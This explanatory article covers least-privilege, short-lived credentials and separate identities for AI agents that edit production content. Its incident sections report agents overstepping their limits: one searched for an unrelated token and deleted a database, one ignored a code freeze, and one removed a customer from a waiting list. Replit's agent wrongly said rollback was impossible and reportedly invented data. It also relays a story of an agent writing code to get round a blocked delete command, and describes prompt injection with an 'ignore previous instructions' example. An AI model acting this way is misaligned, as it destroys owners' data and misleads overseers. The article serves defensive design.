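# Least-privilege, short-lived credentials for AI agents that edit production content

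## Agents, content stores and credentials

Least-privilege, short-lived credentials limit what an AI agent can do to the documents an organisation publishes. Each agent has its own account with only the permissions its job requires, and the credential that grants them expires within minutes or hours. Security engineers developed the principles in the 1970s and 1980s for computers that many people shared. Organisations now need them for agents because agents have begun to write to live content as well as read it.

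An agent in this sense is an AI model that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task that a person has described in ordinary language. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how far classic security principles apply to such systems, uses this definition. The **content store** is the system that holds the documents. It may be a content management system such as WordPress, a Git repository (a set of files with a record of every change to them), a database, or object storage (a cloud service that keeps files in bulk). People usually work in a content store through screens and buttons, while programs, including agents, use its interface, a fixed list of requests such as "fetch this document" or "save this text".

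Agents do two kinds of work in a content store. An **annotator** reads existing documents and attaches labels, notes or scores without changing their text. A **generator** writes new documents or new versions of existing ones.

WordPress.com, a commercial website host, shows how quickly agents have moved from reading content to changing it. In October 2025 it let AI tools query a site's content and settings but not change anything. On 20 March 2026 it also let them create, edit and delete content, according to PPC Land (2026). The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) described human approval at every step. But according to Anthropic's *WordPress* page, which advertises the connection to the company's Claude models, the site owner chooses whether the agent asks before every change or proceeds on its own. If it proceeds on its own, its permissions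 are the main limit on what a mistaken request can do to the live site.

### The example encyclopedia

An imaginary online encyclopedia has 40,000 published articles. Its content store has separate collections for articles, drafts and annotations. Agents work through the articles in batches of 200, so a full pass takes 200 batches.

The annotator reads each article in a batch, labels it (for instance, as a biography or as needing a newer source), and saves the labels in the annotations collection. The generator reads an article, and perhaps the web pages it cites, and saves a revised version in the drafts collection. Neither agent changes the live text. Only the **publisher**, an ordinary program with no AI model in it, may turn an approved draft into a live article. It runs the same fixed steps every time, regardless of what a draft says.

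### What happens when an agent calls the store

To attach a label to an article, the annotator sends the store a request that specifies the action and the document and includes proof of its right to act. The store then checks who sent the request (authentication) and whether that sender may perform that action on that document (authorisation).

An **identity** is the named account under which an agent acts and to which the store logs its actions. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use the older word "principal" and call it "the unit of accountability". If the annotator and the generator shared one account, the log would not show which of them had made a change.

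A **credential** is anything that proves an identity or carries its permissions, such as a password, key or token. A **token** is a credential that the agent presents with each request, usually as a string of characters in the request's header. Most are **bearer tokens**, which work for whoever holds them. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, specifies that the holder need not prove possession of any secret key. Anyone who copies the annotator's token can therefore do whatever the token allows, and the store will log those actions under the annotator's name.

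An identity's **permission set** is the list of actions it may take and the documents on which it may take them. A token's **scope** is the part of that permission set that the token carries, and its **lifetime** is the time between issue and expiry. The annotator's permission set might cover all 40,000 articles, while the token for this morning's batch covers 200 of them and lasts an hour. The standard's own sample also uses a lifetime of one hour (3,600 seconds).

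A **token service**, a trusted program, checks the agent's identity and issues its token. Jones and Hardt require that tokens be protected against alteration, because an agent or a thief could otherwise edit a token to delay its expiry. The token service can add a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes a character, or issue an unguessable reference to a record kept elsewhere.

Under the standard, a request with an expired or invalid token gets error code 401, and the agent may fetch a new token and try again. A request with a valid token but too little scope gets 403, and the reply may include the scope needed. The agent could then request a token with that scope, so the limit holds only if the token service refuses. The standard leaves scope names to whoever runs the token service, so whether a token can cover exactly 200 articles, or only "all articles", depends on the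 platform.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave it its classic statement. In the encyclopedia it works like this:

The annotator needs to read articles and write annotations. It never needs to delete an article, so its permission set has no delete action.

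Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits damage, since a program that goes wrong can harm only what it can reach. They added that it helps whoever has to investigate afterwards. If an article disappears and only one identity in the system can delete articles, the investigator has one program to examine.

Least privilege depends on two other rules. Under default-deny, the store refuses anything that the permission set does not list, so a forgotten entry blocks some work instead of allowing unintended access. Under complete mediation, the store checks every request, even if it has approved a similar one before. A token that carries its own permissions does not fully satisfy the second rule, because it is itself an earlier approval, and the store will keep accepting it after an administrator has changed the permission set. A short lifetime limits how out of date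 that approval can get.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats least privilege as critical for agents because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one hypothetical scenario, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. The error was giving the agent permission to delete logs, which it didn't need to install patches.

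### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. A separate problem arises when a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write there. The company's billing file sat in the same directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote over the bills. In the encyclopedia, the equivalent would be:

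A web page contains a request to rewrite a rival company's article. The generator reads the page and saves the draft using its own account in the content store, where the page's owner has no account.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

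If the generator's token covers drafts of all 40,000 articles, the generator is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because its permission comes from the token service while any text the model has read can determine which article it edits. A token that lists only the 200 articles in the current batch is closer to Hardy's ticket. It limits a misdirected write to 0.5% of the encyclopedia, although the generator can still edit the wrong article within the batch.

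### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege assumes that someone can work out beforehand what a program needs. This is feasible for a phone app, because the app does a fixed set of things and a reviewer can read its code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to read. In their example, a user tells an agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nobody could have listed those permissions before the instruction arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it has read text that strangers may have written.

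Agents also take steps that nobody asked for. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. No attacker was involved, and the assistant was pursuing the goal it had been given.

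Permissions are easier to set for the encyclopedia's annotator than for a general assistant, because the annotator does the same job on every batch. An administrator can write the permission set once and limit each token to its batch. The remaining unpredictability comes mostly from what the agents read.

**Prompt injection** is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form, and engineers fixed it by making the database treat form entries strictly as data. David C argues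 that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. Filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can reword the request endlessly.

Christodorescu and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about separating instructions from data, which they expect would stop many attacks. They see two limits. Agents often should follow instructions they come across, such as a tool's documentation. Text can also influence an agent without instructing it, because the agent has to use what it reads.

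David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do. They should assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls every tool the agent can call. David C also relays a stricter rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a generator reading an anonymous web page from saving even a draft. The encyclopedia's looser rule lets its generator read the page and save the draft, but readers cannot see the draft until someone has approved it.

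### What credentials can and cannot bound

Credentials can stop an agent from taking actions they don't permit, whether the agent misunderstood its task, improvised or obeyed a hidden instruction, because the content store checks the request and not the reason for it. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent erased production data, which an agent without delete permission could not do. This protection holds only if the agent can't get a stronger credential.

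Credentials cannot stop a bad edit inside the grant.

| Event in the encyclopedia | What the store does |
|---|---|
| The annotator asks to delete an article | Refuses: no delete permission |
| The generator tries to overwrite a live article | Refuses: it may write only to drafts |
| A thief uses the annotator's one-hour token the next day | Refuses: the token has expired |
| A thief uses the same token ten minutes after issue | Accepts anything within its scope |
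| The annotator labels a sound article "unreliable" | Accepts |
| The generator saves a draft with a wrong date in it | Accepts |

Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a gate that gives only a yes or a no. In their example, a coding agent needs a secret key to upload a finished program to a server. The agent has a legitimate reason to read the key, so the gate opens, but it does not ensure that the key goes only to that server.

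Bad edits within an agent's permissions are not rare. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from computer code to music notation. Three of the strongest models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up over time. Newer models have replaced those three, and a generator that revises each article once gives errors less chance to accumulate, so the encyclopedia's figure should be lower. But the damage was silent. An access check would not have caught it, because editing the document was the task, and a content store returns the same success code for a draft with a ruined paragraph as for a good one.

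## Three deletions of production data by coding agents

In each of the three incidents below, a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands for its user, deleted a live database, and the owner eventually got the data back. A data store can block a deletion, unlike a bad edit, but nothing blocked these. The cases became public because the founders wrote about them, so the cases show how such deletions happen but not how often.

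### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

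The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The agent sent Railway one request with this token and the volume's ID. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

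Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. That explanation fits the request, which named a volume but no environment, although a model's explanation after the event is not a log of its reasoning.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave unrestricted access ("effectively root") and that nothing warned PocketOS of this when it created one. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access, covering the whole account. He conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious.

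According to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, an account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one environment, such as staging, within one project. A token for staging alone could not have deleted the production volume. But the documentation lists no token limited to managing domains. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its production services, even the narrowest suitable token would probably have let the agent delete the production database.

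The same request deleted the backups that Railway stored with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

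The PocketOS data could be recovered. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up any backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Crane announced it on Sunday 26 April. The "significant data loss" recorded in the OECD's public incident monitor (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026) was therefore temporary.

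A customer could not have relied on this rescue. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway has since extended that delay to API deletions.

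### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

PocketOS had relied partly on written rules telling its agent not to run destructive commands, while Jason Lemkin relied on them almost entirely. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies. He was building an app with Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from a plain-language description. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes a Fast Company report describing the task as building a front end for a database of business contacts.

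Replit gave this agent direct access to the app's database, so it did not have to look for a credential. According to SaaStr's own account, the app had a single database for both development and live use. Lemkin's team had not realised this. Any permission the agent needed to change test data also let it change the live records.

After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

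The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation between Lemkin and the model, and the agent's database permissions were the same after the warnings as before them. SaaStr wrote that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". In the encyclopedia, an administrator could freeze the articles by having the token service issue only read tokens. Once the last write token had expired, the store would reject every edit, regardless of how the generator interpreted the freeze.

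The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried it himself and recovered the data. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still describes the data loss as permanent, which SaaStr's account contradicts.

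Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases and confining the agent to the development one by default. It also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Owners need to check the database separation for themselves, because Replit warns in its current documentation that an app may use a different database if its owner has added the connection details for one.

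### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The third deletion took place at about 11 pm on 26 February 2026, and news of it spread in March. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data and machine learning. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

Grigorev managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a "state file", and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev told the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

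1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new website in the same Terraform project as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep them apart.
2. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. With an empty list, Terraform set about creating around a hundred resources, where he had expected five or six. He had set Claude Code to act without asking permission, so some of them existed before he could stop it.
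3. He told the agent to delete only these duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
4. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder over from his old laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the one for the course platform. He didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed running "destroy", since that would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

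The command deleted the course platform's database, servers and network, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. To get help that quickly, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill.

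Grigorev doesn't identify the credential. The agent ran Terraform and Amazon's command-line program on his laptop, so it presumably had the same access to AWS as he did. That was much broader than the job required. To set up a website and remove some duplicates, the agent needed permission to create and delete that website's resources, but not to delete the database of an unrelated course platform.

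A small setup mistake on a new laptop started the chain of events, and Fortune (2026) described it as the root cause. But if the agent's access had covered only the new website, AWS would have denied the request to delete the course database. Grigorev, who does not blame Claude, told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

Human approval did not help, because Grigorev approved the command while believing that the list contained only duplicates.

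### What would have prevented each deletion

Giving each agent a separate identity, with no other change, would not have prevented any of the three deletions. PocketOS's agent would still have found the domain token, and the other two agents could have done the same damage from new accounts with the same permissions. A separate identity lets an administrator give the agent less access than its user has, but the administrator still has to restrict the agent's permissions.

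A shorter token lifetime would probably have helped PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes its token as long-lived, and the agent found it in a file. Apps that connect through Railway's login system now get access tokens that expire after one hour. A domain token with that limit would have been useless to the agent unless someone had fetched it within the previous hour. Expiry would have made little difference at SaaStr or DataTalks.Club, because the agents there were in the middle of work that their users wanted done and would have received new tokens.

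A narrower scope could have prevented all three deletions, but not every owner had one available. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. SaaStr would first have needed a second database to confine the agent to. Grigorev could have separated his two projects, but he had chosen to have them share a network to save money.

How well a block on deletion works depends on where it applies. If PocketOS had blocked deletion only for the agent's own account, the agent could still have used the domain token. Grigorev could not have blocked all deletion by his agent, because he had asked it to delete duplicates. He needed deletion protection on the production database itself, which he has since turned on in both Terraform and AWS. He points out that a command can turn it off, so the agent must also lack permission to run that command. At SaaStr, a block would have had to cover every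 command that removes data. It would not have stopped the agent from inventing data, which *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports it also did.

Blocking particular commands on the user's computer is a weaker safeguard than withholding the permission. Grigorev retells a story from social media in which someone blocked a coding agent from using the standard delete command, and the agent wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but any agent that can write code and has permission to delete could do the same.

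The answers below are judgements about events that nobody can rerun. The answers for PocketOS also assume that the agent would not have found another powerful token in its files.

| Case | Separate identity | Narrower scope | Shorter lifetime | Bar on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No: the agent used a token made for another purpose | Yes, if the token could only manage domains | Probably: the token could have expired before the agent found it | Yes, on the domain token or the volume; no, on the agent's account alone |
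| Replit and SaaStr | No: the new account would have had the same access | Yes, but only with a separate development database | No, unless the freeze also stopped the agent from getting new tokens | Yes, if it covered every command that removes data |
| DataTalks.Club | No: the new account would have had the same access | Yes, if it covered only the new website | No: the agent was in the middle of its task | Yes, on the production database, if the agent could not switch it off |

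## Separate identities for the annotator, the generator and the publisher

The limits that could have saved the three databases depend on identities, although separate identities alone would not have saved any of them. If the encyclopedia's three programs shared one account, that account would need the permissions of all three, and the annotator would be able to publish.

### Four ways to assign accounts

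Suppose the annotator labels a reliable article on the Suez Canal "unreliable". An editor, Maria, started the annotator that morning, and it is on batch 118 of 200. The account the annotator is using determines which name appears in the log and what an administrator must switch off to prevent more bad labels.

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the administrator switches off |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | `content-agents` | The shared account, which also stops the generator and the publisher |
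| The user's own account | `maria` | Maria's account or login sessions, which also stops her own work |
| One identity per role | `annotator` | The annotator, on every batch |
| One identity per run | `annotator/run-118` | Run 118 only |

If the agents share an account, either could have written the label. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that sharing credentials between people or agents creates accountability gaps.

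Running the agent under the user's own account is the easiest option to set up, because the account already exists. But the agent can then do everything the user, Maria, is allowed to do, including work that has nothing to do with labels, and nobody can tell from the log which changes were hers and which were the agent's. If Maria is allowed to approve drafts, the agent can too, and its approval will look like hers.

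A separate identity for each role shows that the annotator wrote the bad label, so the generator and publisher can keep working while someone investigates. But other bad labels could be on any article the annotator has handled since the pass began. A separate identity for each run narrows the first search to the 200 articles in run 118. If text in one article misled the model, stopping that run may be enough. If the annotator's instructions are wrong, every run will repeat the mistake, and the administrator has to stop the whole role.

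The drawback of an identity per run is that each full pass creates 200 new accounts, and someone has to give each of them permissions. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid that work. An administrator configures the token service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a statement identifying each run, and the token service accepts runs it has no record of and applies its own policy to them. The platform never reuses an identifier, so an old log entry cannot later point to the wrong run. The proposal is exploratory, and none of the companies its authors come from (Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity) has committed to building it.

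The encyclopedia uses a simpler compromise, with one identity per role and the run number in every token and log entry. An investigator can still find the 200 articles, and an administrator can stop run 118 by blocking new tokens for it at the token service.

### Proving identity without a stored password

The token service has to check that a program asking for the annotator's token really is the annotator. An administrator could give the annotator a password or a permanent key, but the annotator would have to store it where another program might find it, as PocketOS's agent found its token in a file. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls permanent keys an "antipattern" for identifying agents. Such a key doesn't show who is using it, and it tends to stay in use for a long time because it is difficult to replace.

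Instead, the platform that runs the agent can vouch for it, a process called attestation. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used open standard for the resulting identities. The annotator's SPIFFE identifier might be:

`spiffe://encyclopedia.example/agent/annotator`

The first part, `encyclopedia.example`, is the trust domain, the group of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. The rest identifies the program. The identifier is not a secret and proves nothing by itself, so the annotator also needs a signed document showing that the identifier belongs to it. It gets one as follows:

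1. An administrator writes a rule that a program started from the approved annotator software, on the encyclopedia's own servers, receives this identifier.
2. The annotator starts and asks an identity service on the same machine for its document. It gives no password.
3. The identity service asks the operating system and the hosting platform which program made the request and what software it is running.
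4. If the answers match the rule, the identity service issues a signed document with the identifier and an expiry time.
5. The annotator presents the document to the token service, which checks the signature and issues a token for the content store.
6. Before the document expires, the identity service checks the annotator again and replaces it.

A SPIFFE identity document can be a certificate or a signed token. The certificate works together with a private key that the annotator never sends, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it. The token is simpler but lacks this protection because it is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds it.

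Attestation establishes which program is running, but not what input its model has received, so an annotator that is following a hidden instruction still passes the check. Anyone who can change the rule in step 1, or who controls the hosting platform, can obtain the annotator's identity for another program. An organisation therefore has to protect its identity service at least as carefully as its content store.

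Kasselman and colleagues want every agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. Its credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The program around the language model holds the credentials and makes the calls. The model must never have access to them, so a hidden instruction cannot make it reveal them. Organisations must also keep durable logs of authorisation decisions, with enough detail to reconstruct what an agent did and on what authority.

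These recommendations come from the July 2026 version of an internet draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, an identity company. An internet draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and is continuing it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The details may change, but the draft mostly combines existing standards, and an organisation can already use SPIFFE.

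### Identifying the person as well as the agent

When Maria asks the generator to revise the Suez Canal article, the log should record both identities. An entry with only the generator's identity doesn't show who asked for the revision, and one with only Maria's makes it look as though she wrote the draft herself.

A token can carry both names in its claims, the labelled fields that the token service fills in and signs. The `sub` claim, short for "subject", identifies the person for whom the agent is working. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the agent:

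```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://encyclopedia.example/agent/generator" }
}
```

The `act` claim comes from the standard for token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different field, `client_id`, and also use `sub` for the person. They require the content store to consider both names when deciding whether to allow a request. In the encyclopedia, a request succeeds only if both Maria and the generator have permission for it. Maria may delete articles, but the generator cannot delete one for her because it lacks that permission. If Maria may edit only geography articles, the generator cannot revise a biography for her.

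Some jobs run without a person starting them. If the annotator runs every night on a schedule, its token should identify only the annotator. The log would be misleading if the token also named Maria because she set up the schedule two years ago, so the encyclopedia records the owner of each schedule separately.

NIST is working on the same link between agents and people. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity needs to include. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed project would examine logs that let an investigator trace an action to an agent and then to the person who authorised it. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that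 NIST is considering SPIFFE and OAuth, the family of standards behind most access tokens. The IETF draft is also based on both. The project does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it could help the encyclopedia manage its own generator but not a stranger's agent that tries to edit an article.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. Shortly before that, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) added a set of design principles to NIST's blog series on the subject.

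Recording people's names creates a privacy risk. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents implies for the people they act for. If the generator sent Maria's name to every website it consulted, outsiders could learn which editor was working on which subject. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information in tokens as possible. One way to do this is to send an unreadable reference, which the content store can look up with the token service.

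### Keeping the generator from approving its own drafts

The publisher makes a draft live when it finds an approval label for that draft in the annotations collection. If the generator could write to that collection, it could approve its own work. It might do so because of a hidden instruction on a web page, or because it mistook approval for the last step of its task.

Separation of duties means that no single identity can complete a sensitive action alone. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for a similar rule in 1975: a lock with two keys is safer because no single accident or deception can open it. In the encyclopedia, the generator writes drafts but not labels. An editor, or an annotator assigned to check drafts, writes the approval label but cannot change the draft. The publisher can change live articles but cannot write drafts or labels.

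The publisher also compares the identity that saved the draft with the one that approved it, and refuses to publish if they match. With a shared account they would always match, so the check would block every draft unless it was turned off. If each run has its own identity, the publisher must compare roles as well as full names. Otherwise `generator/run-12` could approve a draft by `generator/run-11`.

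If Maria clicks "approve" in the generator's own chat window, the only evidence of her click may be a message from the generator, which requested the approval. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept such a click as authorisation by itself. The token service should grant the permission only after obtaining her confirmation separately, for example through a notification on her phone.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

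Agents can also start other agents. The generator might start a sub-agent to check the sources of the Suez Canal article while the generator works on the next one. If the generator passes on its own token, which is the simplest way to give access, the sub-agent can rewrite drafts of all 200 articles in the batch, even though it only needs to read one. It will also mostly be reading web pages that strangers wrote.

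When one agent passes authority to another, that authority should therefore only narrow. If it could widen, a generator that cannot write approval labels could start a sub-agent that can, and the separation of duties would fail. When a draft needs a label, the encyclopedia's scheduler starts an annotator, which gets a token under its own identity.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, begin from the assumption that an attacker completely controls what the model produces. They consider a system well governed only if an agent in that condition still cannot exceed the authority it received. They derive eight requirements:

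| Requirement | In the encyclopedia |
|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a person's grant | An investigator can follow a sub-agent's request through the generator to Maria |
| Each handover can only narrow authority | The source checker cannot reach the other 199 articles |
| A token works only for the program that received it | A thief cannot use the annotator's token from another machine |
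| Credentials are short-lived | The source checker's token expires soon after its task |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Nobody has to remember to replace the annotator's key |
| Withdrawals take effect promptly everywhere | Stopping the generator also stops its sub-agents |
| The log is complete and shows tampering | An agent cannot quietly remove its own entries |
| Software outside the model makes the access decisions | The store refuses a deletion whatever the model has concluded |

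They consider the last requirement the most important. If the model decides what is allowed, an attacker who controls the model also controls the decision.

The paper tests the design with a small broker that stands between agents and tools, issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every call. The test ran 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent that had inherited the main agent's credential could take all 8,100. With a narrowed token, it could take only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. The size of this gap depends on the size of the environment. The more useful result is that a narrowed token's reach does not grow with the environment. If the encyclopedia doubled to 80,000 articles, the source checker could still read only one article.

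The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity document, so the scheme is no more secure than the attestation behind it. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They tested scripted agents, not live models. Their experiment shows that narrowed tokens confine an agent when the infrastructure works correctly, but it doesn't show how often real agents are hijacked or how hard it is to choose the right permissions for each task. The broker also cannot block misuse within the task, so a hijacked source checker can still report that a bad source is sound.

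Choosing the permissions is the harder practical problem, because the generator writes its request to the sub-agent in ordinary language. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate such a request into permissions, but their draft does not specify how. The encyclopedia can avoid the problem for routine work by defining a few kinds of sub-agent in advance, each with a fixed set of permissions.

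An organisation cannot assume that its software already narrows authority. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these three popular toolkits for building agents met any of the eight requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, met some of them at least partly, but it did not narrow authority at each handover. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Separate identities make no difference on such a server, because it does not check who is calling.

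Token exchange does not fill this gap by itself. When the generator hands work to a sub-agent, the new token can contain one `act` claim inside another, listing the sub-agent first and then the generator. This gives an investigator the chain of agents, but the store bases its decision on the current actor and the token's scope, so a token with a complete delegation record can still grant far too much access. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms, designed for one organisation and a few handovers, do not adequately limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions to handle longer chains. Both are early drafts. The encyclopedia limits the problem by not letting its sub-agents start further agents.

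### When both agents run the same model

The annotator and the generator may be the same model under two identities. If the generator misdates a battle because the model has the date wrong, the annotator will probably accept the date. One hidden instruction can also mislead both if the generator copies it from a web page into a draft and the annotator reads the draft. Requiring approval from a second identity may therefore add little protection.

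This objection is correct about approval, but it does not apply to permissions, because the store enforces those independently of both models. If a hidden instruction takes control of both agents, the generator can save a false draft, the annotator can approve it, and the publisher will publish it. But the two agents still cannot delete an article or change one outside their batches, and the log will show which identity took each step.

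The encyclopedia should therefore not treat the annotator's approval as an independent check on facts. A human editor should write the approval label for edits where a mistake could do real harm, such as those to biographies of living people. A fixed program can check simpler things, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited source. Using another developer's model for the annotator would probably reduce shared errors, but a hidden instruction could still mislead both models.

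## Permission sets and what content platforms can express

The encyclopedia's administrator has to decide what the annotator, the generator and the publisher each need to do with articles, drafts and annotations. The content platform then has to grant each of them exactly those permissions, and many platforms can't. Railway, for example, documents no token limited to managing domains.

### The permission table

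Reading, creating, updating and deleting apply to all three collections. Publishing changes a live article, so the table counts it under articles.

| Identity | Collection | Read | Create | Update | Publish | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Articles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Annotator | Drafts | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Annotator | Annotations | Yes | Yes | No | – | No |
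| Generator | Articles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Generator | Drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Generator | Annotations | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Publisher | Articles | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Publisher | Drafts | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Publisher | Annotations | Yes | No | No | – | No |

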